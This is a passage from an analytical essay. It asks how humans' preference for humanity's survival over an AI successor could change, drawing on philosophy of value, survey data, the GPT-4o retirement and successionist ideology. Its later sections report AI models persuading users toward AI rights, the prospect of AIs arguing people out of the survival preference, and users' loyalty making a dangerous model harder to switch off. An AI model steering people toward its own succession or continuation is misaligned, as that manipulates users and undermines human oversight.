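It can still be hard to tell whether she has clarified her wish or changed it. Suppose at twenty she read a novel in which kindly robots outlived the last humans, and she cried at the ending even though the robots teased, made promises and mourned. That would suggest her wish was once about humans in particular. She may have good reasons for the new wish, but she would be wrong to think she had wanted it all along.

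In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) doubts that making an end more specific is a way of assessing it. We can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get any exercise. Likewise, Nora could decide exactly what "humanity" means and still not know whether its survival is worth wanting.

### When the wish conflicts with something else

Now suppose Nora has to vote on a plan to reserve nearly all electricity for human use. It would make humanity a little more likely to survive, but it would shut down the AI she loves.

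Hume's followers can do more than tell Nora to find the best means to each of her ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe how Humeans can also criticise one desire by reference to a person's others, for example when a wish for leisure would interfere with a career that matters more to them. In the most developed version of this view, a person considers how well each option would satisfy all their preferences, given how likely each outcome is. Nora should then vote for whichever option best satisfies hers. But her other preferences only outweigh the losing wish, so if she votes against the plan, she may still want humanity to be safer, just as an overworked lawyer still wants a holiday.

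Henry Richardson thinks that reflection can change the wishes themselves. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick assumed that we can rationally settle a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson replies that we can instead "prune and adjust", as John Rawls recommended, revising general principles in the light of particular judgments and vice versa until they support one another. By revising her views this way, Nora might stop wanting humanity to be as safe as possible however much that harms others, and start wanting humans and AIs to flourish side by side.

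But Nora could also remove the conflict by caring less about the AI. Richardson leaves the decision to her own reflection, so two people who began with the same values could revise them in opposite directions and both be reasonable. This approach doesn't provide reasons that would persuade everybody, but we often accept that elsewhere. When two people love both their work and their home town but can't have both, one may move away and the other stay, and we don't usually conclude that either reasoned badly.

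People can keep a value after deciding they should give it up. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives the example of someone who realises that caring about her appearance gets in the way of her commitment to equality. She thinks she ought not to care about it, but she still does. Nora could also decide that her preference for humans is unjustified and still feel it for the rest of her life. Callard also explains why it would not help to ask whether someone who loved only AIs would want humanity to last. Nora is not that person, so she can't learn from the answer what she herself should value.

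### How a means can become an end

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) describes how people come to love money. At first they want it only for what it will buy. Later many want it for its own sake, and may want to have it more than to spend it. Mill thought money had by then become part of their happiness and was no longer just a means to it.

Nora's attitude to the AI changed in the same way. She first valued it for translating letters. They finished the letters years ago, but she would now want it to go on existing even if it never helped her again. Her love of humanity may have a similar history, if as a child she wanted people around because they fed her and played with her.

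Mill's example shows that a value can be final now even though it began as a means, but it does not show that the change was reasonable. Misers have not discovered anything about money that the rest of us missed. Schmidtz tries to show how a person could acquire a final value for good reasons, using only ordinary reasoning about means and ends:

1. As a teenager, Kate wants to settle on a career, though she has no idea which.
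2. She chooses surgery, and this achieves her goal of settling on a career.
3. Having achieved that goal, she no longer has it as something to pursue.
4. She comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.
5. So she had a reason to *choose* surgery as an end, even though she does not *pursue* it as a means to anything else.

Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal a "maieutic" end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. One could object that Kate must still be pursuing surgery for the sake of having a career. Schmidtz replies that people can begin something for one reason and continue it for another. A lecturer might cultivate a love of writing to get a university job, and still love writing after retiring. People also come to love someone gradually, often because they wanted someone to love.

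Nora could have grown to love the AI in this way because she was lonely and wanted somebody to care about. But this gives her no reason to stop caring about humanity. Schmidtz holds that people need no reason to keep ends they never chose, such as the wish to survive, but do need a reason to reject them. The main reasons he considers are that an end leaves a person with less to live for, or conflicts with their other ends. For example, a chess champion's devotion to the game may weaken his capacity to care about anything else. If Nora had been so frightened of human extinction that she could enjoy nothing, she might have reason to give up her wish for humanity to continue. Otherwise she is better off caring about both the AI and humanity.

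Like the threat from the demon who wanted to be valued, these reasons concern only whether *having* a value is good for Nora, not whether what she values deserves to be valued. Schmidtz accepts this limit, and claims only that people can be rational in choosing their ends, not that the ends themselves are rational.

### Getting to know a new kind of value

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for anyone deciding whether to have a new kind of experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains part of the problem with Paul's example of the durian fruit. Other people can tell you that it smells of dead rats, or that everyone either loves it or hates it, but you won't know what it is like until you taste it. Some experiences, such as having a child, may also change what you care about. You then can't work out beforehand how good the experience would be,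 and it is unclear whether to judge it by the values you have now or by those you would have afterwards.

Nora would have faced both problems if somebody had asked her at thirty whether she would like to love an AI. Paul suggests that people can still choose such experiences rationally if they want to discover what their new preferences would be. Callard (2017) objects in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* that this reason is too general, because it would support having a child and emigrating equally well.

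Nora's case may be easier than the durian case. Randell's *Familiar transformative experiences* lists several philosophers who think people can imagine transformative experiences in advance, and Nora had at least already loved people. She also never had to make one large decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love changes us little by little, and that neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them is transformative.

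Paul's problem is about choosing before having an experience. Nora now knows what loving an AI is like, so she may be able to judge its value. But the experience may also have changed how she judges. The chess champion, for example, is perfectly satisfied with a life of chess, partly because chess has left him unable to enjoy anything else.

Callard's theory covers the period between not seeing a value and seeing it. She contrasts two ways of changing yourself. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she gave up being a vegetarian because she valued being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation, since the change served a value she already had. Bill, on the other hand, has never liked classical music, but he takes a class and listens to a piece every night to try to acquire a value he cannot yet fully see. Callard calls this aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls Bill's reasons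 "proleptic" because he acts on a partial grasp of music's value and knows that he has more to learn.

Nora might have aspired in this way. Perhaps the AI said something early on that struck her as kind, and she wondered whether there was something in the AI to care about. She read about how it worked, asked it difficult questions, and tried to separate what it was like from what she wanted it to be. On Callard's view, she would then have changed herself, for reasons she only half understood at the time.

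*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book on aspiration, objects that her aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Nora, at least, plainly enjoyed the conversations. A more serious difficulty for Nora is that Callard applies the distinction only to changes for the better. Someone joining a cult may also act on early hints of something wonderful, work hard to appreciate it and feel that they are learning. To know whether Nora was learning or going astray, we would have to know whether the AI was worth loving, and her experience alone may not settle that.

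Aspiration also does more to explain how people gain values than how they lose them. Parents who come to love a second child do not usually stop loving the first. Loving an AI could give Nora a reason to drop her preference for a human future over an AI one, because she would then care about beings in both. But it would not by itself give her a reason to stop wanting humanity to last.

### When feelings just drift

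Nora may have no such story. Perhaps the AI was always available and pleasant, her human friends died or moved away, and her feelings changed without her noticing. Callard compares such changes to losing an accent after years abroad. These changes happen to people, who cannot explain them as a response to anything they saw as a reason.

The table shows whether, on each view, Nora would have revised her values for a reason. It leaves out Paul, whose argument is only about new experiences.

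| What happened | Humean view | Specifying ends and making them fit | Choosing ends for a purpose | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She corrected a false belief | Yes, though only the belief was unreasonable | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she gained no new value |
| She worked out what "humanity" meant | Only if she found out what she already wanted | Yes, if the new meaning fits her other ends better | No, she only made the end more specific | Yes, but she gained no new value |
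| Her wish conflicted with another end | She had a reason to rank it lower, not to drop it | Yes, and she could revise either end | Yes, if dropping it left her with more to live for | Yes, if she acted on her conclusion, but she gained no new value |
| She got to know a new kind of value | No, the experience was only a cause | Yes, if she learned from it what was worth wanting | Yes, if the new attachment gave her more to live for | Yes, if she worked to understand it |
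| Her feelings drifted | No | No | No, though the result might still be good for her | No |

In real life it would be hard to know which row applied. People who drift can usually think of reasons afterwards, and may sincerely believe those reasons moved them. One rough test is to imagine taking the reasons away. Suppose Nora learned for certain that the AI had never felt anything. If her old attachment to a human future returned, her reasons had probably helped cause the change. If it didn't return, they probably hadn't, although a habit of ten years might also outlast the reasons that began it.

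### Was it only a means all along?

Even if an AI could change Nora's mind, she may still have valued humanity for its own sake, and not just for what people gave her. A violinist who gives up music to care for a sick child may have loved music for its own sake, and music was never a means to looking after the child. Mill's misers show that a means can become an end, and there is no reason why an end could not later become a mere means or stop mattering.

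The way a value disappears can be better evidence of whether it was final. Schmidtz notes that if Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be one as soon as she stopped wanting prestige. Similarly, if Nora stopped caring about humanity's future as soon as the AI kept her company, and began caring again whenever the service went down, she probably wanted humanity to continue because people kept her company.

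She could also work out what she meant by "humanity" and find that she had only ever wanted *Homo sapiens* to last for the sake of something else, like the historian who wanted the species to carry on human culture. But she would have wanted it for that reason even if she had never met an AI.

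## How could the preference change slowly?

Nora's feelings about humanity's future changed over ten years of conversation with an AI. A population's feelings could change without anyone changing their mind, if people who prefer a human future die and later generations never come to share the preference. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period. Regular polls would show a falling share of people who prefer a human future either way, but the two processes have different causes, and people sometimes change their minds much faster than generations are replaced.

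### An invented example

Suppose that 90% of adults of every age prefer a human future to an equally good AI one. Each year 1.5% of adults die, and the same number of people turn eighteen, of whom only 60% have the preference. With these invented figures, the share of adults who have it changes each year by

0.015 × (60 − 90) = −0.45 percentage points.

Suppose 90% of today's adults want humanity to continue, but only 60% of the adults who replace them do. After 20 years, the share among all adults has fallen to 81%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the oldest always die first, the last of today's adults will be gone after about 67 years, and the fall will stop at 60% unless later generations care even less.

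The same formula gives the maximum speed of replacement. If everyone who died had the preference and nobody who turned eighteen did, the share would fall by 1.5 points a year. If the share in a poll changes faster than that for long, people must be changing their minds, a process that has no such limit. If 2% of the people with the preference gave it up each year and nobody acquired it, the share would fall by 1.8 points in the first year, four times as much as in the example.

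A poll showing that young people care less than old people about humanity's survival would not show that the preference was dying out. Perhaps every generation starts out caring less and grows more attached with age, just as children seem to learn to put humans before animals. The share of people who hold the preference would then stay level. To find out whether the preference was fading or just growing with age, researchers would have to ask people born in the same decade the same question many years apart.

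### Is concern for AIs growing?

The most useful tracking survey is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, although its questions are about AIs rather than whether humanity should continue. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has run it five times with nationally representative samples of American adults: 1,232 in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026.

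The survey defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Participants then say how much they agree with statements such as "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". The table gives the share who agreed to any degree, excluding those with no opinion.

| Statement about sentient AIs | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 75% | 71% | 64% |
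| I support developing welfare standards to protect them | 59% | 58% | 51% |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% | 45% | 37% |
| I support a global ban on developing them | 58% | 62% | 69% |

Support for giving AIs legal rights also fell, from 38% in 2023 to 31% in 2026. So as AIs became far more capable and more widely used, Americans became less concerned for them.

Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell by 11 points in five years, or 2.2 points a year, which is too fast for generational replacement alone, so many people must have changed their minds. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true fall could be nearer 7. Replacement alone could cause even a 7-point fall only if almost everyone who died agreed with the statement and almost nobody who turned eighteen did.

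Growing fear is a more likely explanation for people's declining concern for AI welfare than a loss of belief that today's AIs are sentient. According to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), about 17% think some current AIs are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that the share who expect such machines to harm people rose from 69% to more than 82%. After the survey's second wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that people who see AI as more dangerous may care less about how AIs are treated. The evidence was thin then, since only nine of their 93 comparisons had changed significantly, but the later results fit. Still, the two trends could move together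 without one causing the other. Anthis told Gault that people were also reacting to job losses, data centres and AI-generated "slop", any of which could make them less sympathetic to AIs in general.

These results don't show that the wish for humanity to survive has grown stronger, and more concern for AIs would not have shown that it was fading. In the 2026 wave, 64% said sentient AIs deserve respect and 85% wanted AIs to be subservient to humans, so at least about half of the participants must have agreed with both. People can want AIs treated kindly and still want humans to remain in charge, which requires humans to survive.

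### Are young people closer to AIs?

Cohort replacement would weaken the preference only if younger generations held it less strongly. This might be true of people who grow up talking to AIs. The table compares age groups using Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults, and Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 4,031 adults who use the internet. The second row comes from Rainie and Husser and the others from Pew.

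| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use AI for emotional or social purposes | 36% | 38% | 17% | 14% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect AI to be good for society | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to think AI will do harm. Their opinion seems to be getting worse. A Gallup survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, reported in The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026), found that the share who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% in a year. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. About a sixth of that age group is replaced every two years as people turn 18 or 30, so replacement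 alone could explain the 12-point rise only if the share expecting job losses were about 72 points higher among those entering the group than among those leaving it. Most of the rise must therefore come from people who stayed in the group and changed their minds.

Young people are not more hostile to AI on every measure. YouGov found in February 2026 that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, although only a minority of each age group did. And someone who expects AI to take their job might still accept conscious AIs as humanity's heirs. But there is little sign so far that growing up with AI makes people fond of it.

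### Does contact with AIs make people care about them?

In 2024 the AIMS researchers gave their survey to a second group of 1,510 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In this group 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. Yet their average moral concern for AIs was 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.94 in the main sample, and fewer of them believed that sentient AIs already existed. Differences in age, politics, income and experience with AI did not explain most of this gap (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

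People who read and watched more about AI tended to show more moral concern for it, but, as with science fiction fans, the sympathy may have come first. The same problem affects any comparison between people who talk to AIs a lot and people who don't. To learn how contact affects moral concern, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an AI companion for several months or go without one.

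Emotional reliance may matter more than contact. In the survey by Rainie and Husser, 27% of all adults and 66% of daily chatbot users used AI for emotional or social purposes. Some of the people who use it this way may come to feel as Nora did. Others may hate the thought of losing a chatbot, as they would a diary, without thinking it has interests of its own.

People are also relying on AI more in practice. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers. But 69% of all adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, which means that many who rely on AI are also uneasy about it.

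Relying on others can also make people care less about them, as seems to happen with meat-eaters and the animals they eat. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, and many insisted that those people felt less or deserved less.

People who want humanity to continue only for the work it does could still come to want this less as they rely on AIs for more of that work.

### Would legal rights change people's feelings?

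Legal recognition could make AIs more familiar as members of society. If an AI could own property, sign a lease or sue for mistreatment, children would grow up thinking of it as something that has interests. But this may not make people care about AIs, since companies have long been able to do all of this and few people would grieve for a company.

The effect may also depend on how the law changes. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied attitudes to gay people before and after American states legalised same-sex marriage. Prejudice was already falling, and it fell faster after a state chose to legalise. But after the Supreme Court imposed legalisation on the remaining states in 2015, prejudice there rose. Only 31% of Americans favour legal rights for sentient AIs, so a court that granted them now might provoke a similar backlash.

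### How fast have other values changed?

In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. By 2022, 71% did. Support rose by an average of 1.7 points a year, slightly faster than it could have through generational replacement alone, even if everyone who died had been an opponent and everyone who turned eighteen a supporter. Young people were more supportive throughout, so replacement helped, but a great many people must also have changed their minds.

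Personal contact was one reason support for same-sex marriage grew. In a 2013 Pew poll, about a third of the people who had come to support it said they changed their minds because they knew someone gay. Often they had loved this friend or relative before learning that he or she was gay. AIs lack this advantage because people usually know that a chatbot is an AI before they have any feelings about it.

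Concern for animals has changed more slowly, and more in what people say than in what they do. Between 2008 and 2015, the share of Americans who told Gallup that animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation rose from 25% to 32%, or one point a year. But 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999, and 4% did in 2023. Unlike supporting same-sex marriage, giving up meat requires most people to change what they eat every day.

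Accepting AIs as humanity's heirs could resemble either case. If the handover were a thousand years away, people could accept it without giving anything up, and opinion might shift as easily as it did on marriage. If AIs were competing with people for land and electricity now, accepting them would require large sacrifices, and people might change as little as they have in what they eat.

### Does moral concern always widen?

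Singer describes an expanding circle of moral concern. As *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises it, the circle has grown from kin to tribe, nation, humanity and then animals, and each time people had to overcome resistance based on how different the outsiders seemed. If the pattern holds, AIs that can suffer might be next.

History also contains many reversals. Black men voted in large numbers across the American South after the Civil War, but by the early twentieth century southern states had taken the vote from nearly all of them. German Jews had been full citizens for more than sixty years when the Nazis stripped them of citizenship in 1935. Support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, according to Gallup.

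The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that some beings have dropped out of the moral circle almost entirely. People in many ancient societies felt strong duties to gods, spirits and dead ancestors, and most people in rich countries now feel few or none. A defender of Singer could reply that we still care about everyone we believe in, and have merely stopped believing in spirits. That seems fair, but it means that people can also exclude someone by ceasing to believe that anyone is there. One participant in the 2026 AIMS survey called AIs "non-living tools". If that view spread, people could exclude conscious AIs while sincerely believing that they cared about every being that can suffer.

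Even if people's moral concern widened to include AIs, they could still want humanity to last, as Nora could after she came to love an AI. People who came to care about whales did not become more willing to see humans die out.

Opinion might also split. Anthis told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who flatly oppose AIs and people who care about them and want to develop alongside them. The average opinion could then stay the same for decades while the two groups moved apart. The effect of cohort replacement would depend partly on which group had more children and passed its values on to them. If people who were close to AIs had fewer children, replacement could make the preference for a human future more common.

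## How could it change quickly?

Attitudes sometimes change within months or a few years, though Nora took ten years to stop minding the thought of AIs inheriting the Earth, and generational replacement takes decades. The survival preference could weaken that quickly if many people grew attached to AIs at once, if an ideology made replacement by AIs attractive, or if AIs argued people out of the preference. AI accidents, job losses and disputes over AI rights could strengthen it just as quickly.

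### Losing GPT-4o

People can become attached to a chatbot within weeks, and losing it can be painful. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a twelve-week study of 25 users, whose relationships with chatbots generally developed gradually. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts how, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users grieved as if their companions had died. After another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services.

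GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Afterwards, one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February, amid even more protest than in August.

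Lai and Wu both studied posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482 | 61,846 |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Languages | English only | 38 |
| Emotional attachment | 27% of posts | 37% of posts that gave a reason |
| Reliance on practical help | 13% of posts | 11% of posts that gave a reason |

The people who posted were probably among the most upset, and in Wu's sample they posted about ten times each. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026. That figure understates its appeal, because people who didn't pay could no longer choose it. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

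Attachment to one AI would weaken the preference for a human future only if it widened into concern for AIs in general. Users' attachment to GPT-4o often didn't extend even to its successors, which they called "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One user, who had named the AI Rui, told others that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". This resembles the attachment to a particular valuable thing that Cohen describes, and it isn't a reason to want a galaxy full of other AIs. None of the reasons in Wu's classification was a wish for AIs to replace humanity.

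However, a quarter of the posts that gave a reason appealed to wider values, such as how society should treat relationships between humans and AIs. Attachment may therefore create support for AI rights sooner than support for replacement. It could also affect what happens to humanity without changing anyone's view of extinction. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that people may fight to keep a model running because it responds so well to their emotions. If that model were dangerous, their loyalty would make it harder to switch off.

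### An ideology that relieves discomfort

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, describes a pressure that is strongest among the people who build AI. His essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is about why successionist ideas might spread, whether or not they are true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who build AI have heard the argument that humans may not stay in control of minds far more powerful than their own. They keep building it, and they also want to think of themselves as good.
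2. Other thoughts about AI are painful too. Humans might become obsolete or die out, and anyone who resists might end up on the losing side. People also find it hard to believe that progress, which has usually made life better, could be a disaster this time.
3. Ideas that relieve this discomfort spread more easily.
4. The most soothing ideas would tell AI developers that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.
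5. People can put such ideas together from existing ones, for example that humans are cruel, that excluding AIs is bigotry, that AIs are our children, or that nobody can stop them.
6. So some people will come to see humanity's replacement as good, heroic or inevitable.

Kulveit cites many examples of these ingredients. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compares AIs to children, whom we guide but do not control. Barnett and two co-authors have argued that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it.

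Kulveit expects the discomfort to be greatest among people close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful AI approaches. Successionism does seem to be concentrated among these people. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told her it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit.

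It is harder to tell how common the view is. Samuel calls it highly influential. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but doubts that many people hold this view. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says its supporters are still few but growing in number. These are impressions rather than counts, and Samuel's comes partly from a room that Faggella had filled with sympathisers.

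Some people who sound like successionists want something else. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and minds (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). Others favour "handover", in which humanity survives but lets an AI decide its future. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this (cited in Williams, 2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*). Even if that estimate is right, those people may want humanity to continue as much as anyone does.

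The evidence that discomfort causes successionism is weaker still. The roboticist Hans Moravec was calling future machines our "mind children" in 1988, long before anyone was close to building them. Barnett rejected favouring the human species in 2024, a year before he co-founded a company that aims to automate work, so that job cannot have produced the view. Shapiro stopped believing in AI succession while AI was advancing quickly. Kulveit can reply that old ideas spread further once people need them, and that successionism is only one of several ways to ease the discomfort. Many developers instead tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

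One commenter objected that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they too might enjoy feeling heroic. The objection seems right. To find out whether discomfort matters, researchers would have to ask the same people about their work and views over several years. Kulveit's account would gain support if people became more successionist after joining an AI company, but not if successionists were simply more likely to join one.

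### Thresholds and hidden preferences

Ideas can also spread suddenly because people wait to see what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to join first.

Suppose instead that 100 people are deciding whether to say openly that AIs should inherit the Earth, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 says it without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have said it.

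If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still speaks, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people who speak falls from 100 to 1.

More generally, let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. When *r* people have spoken, the total grows to *F*(*r*), and it stops growing when

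*F*(*r*) = *r*.

In the original group, *F*(*r*) is *r* + 1 until everyone has spoken. After the change, *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops at one person. Nobody could predict from a poll of average opinion which group would change.

The economist Timur Kuran argues that people often hide what they want. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989. Many citizens had privately opposed these governments for years but kept quiet until enough others protested, so what people said in public changed within weeks.

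Some successionists hide their views. Samuel could attend the symposium only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers, because the other attendees knew their position was taboo. Loyalty to humanity could be equally awkward to admit there. When former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that AI should remain a tool, Faggella called him brave. If successionism became normal inside AI companies, employees who disliked it might keep quiet, and outsiders would overestimate its support.

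It is hard to prove that someone is hiding a preference, because a sincere denial can look the same as a strategic one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that he or the company supports handover. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

There is little sign that many ordinary people secretly want AIs to take over. Polls let people say so fairly privately, but in a Blue Rose Research poll that Teslo reported in November 2026, 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. On 5 October 2026 Musk, who had once argued against Page, posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that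 many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. The post had 5.6 million views and about 20,000 likes, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying. If millions of people had been waiting for someone famous to speak first, they could have joined in then, but a single ambiguous post is a weak test.

Even a successful cascade might not change what people value. Someone who praises AI succession because all their colleagues do may still want humanity to last, and could stop praising it as soon as the colleagues stopped.

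### Can AIs talk people out of it?

AIs can also change people's minds by arguing with them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. They estimated that an AI using the most persuasive methods would shift people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and the views of those who initially disagreed by about 26. It would persuade them mainly by giving them a lot of information. However, the methods that made AIs more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

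In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the effect of the most persuasive AI faded as much, a 26-point change would shrink to about 10 points.

People's views of famous politicians were harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points out of 100. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, AIs moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

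None of these conversations was about human extinction, so we can only guess how much AIs could change people's minds about it. People who dread the end of humanity may be as hard to persuade as committed voters. But most people have probably never compared a human future with an equally good AI one, so their preference between the two might be as easy to change as their opinion on an unfamiliar policy.

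AIs could also persuade far more people at once than any human campaigner. Hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models. If a company made a popular model speak more warmly about AI succession, it could push all the model's users toward that view on the same day. Kulveit observes that some GPT-4o personas have already persuaded people to campaign for AI rights. But he notes that companies want their AIs to appear harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. A company could just as easily train its AI to praise humanity.

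### Accidents and lost jobs

If American opinion of AI was changing in autumn 2026, it was becoming less favorable. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

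If accidents harden attitudes quickly, opinion should jump after alarming news. The evidence is mixed. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken in September, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But Landymore (2026), in *Growing Majority of Americans Convinced That AI Is Bad for Society*, reports that a growing majority see AI as bad for society. Both findings could be true, since someone can find a chatbot useful at home and still think AI is bad for the country.

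Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the question asked. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Yet 58% of people in the Blue Rose poll said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Many people may want less AI but not have decided how much less.

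Much of the anger is also directed at people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who blames those leaders for an accident could become more hostile to them without becoming more attached to the human species.

Job losses could affect far more people than accidents do. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with those developing it. In the Blue Rose poll, 65% opposed a world without work and 20% welcomed one. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running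 on the motorway day and night.

A driver like Theusch might become more determined that humans should stay in charge because he wants to protect his income. A generous pension could then weaken his determination. But a long conflict could lead drivers, teachers and programmers to think of themselves as humans defending their own kind, much as wars have strengthened national loyalties. They might then care about humanity for its own sake, and a pension would no longer change their minds.

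### Quarrels over AI rights

In *AI rights will divide us*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola predicts that people will not all decide at once that AIs are sentient and deserve rights. He expects a long and possibly bitter disagreement, for several reasons:

- Philosophers and scientists may be unable to settle whether an AI can feel anything. In a survey of philosophers, 39% thought future AIs might be conscious and 27% thought this implausible.
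- Many people will love AI companions that seem human, and some AIs may ask for protection or freedom.
- Companies could earn trillions of dollars by owning AI workers, and would lose that income if the AIs owned themselves.
- People worried about safety may fear that free AIs would take power from humans. Developers can copy AIs easily, so if each had a vote, they could soon outnumber human voters.

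The last reason ties the quarrel most directly to humanity's survival. People can protect an animal from cruelty without giving it power over them, but if they grant AIs votes and property, humans could lose control of their own future. Opponents of AI rights might therefore come to see every concession as a threat to the species, while supporters might see every refusal as cruelty to someone they love.

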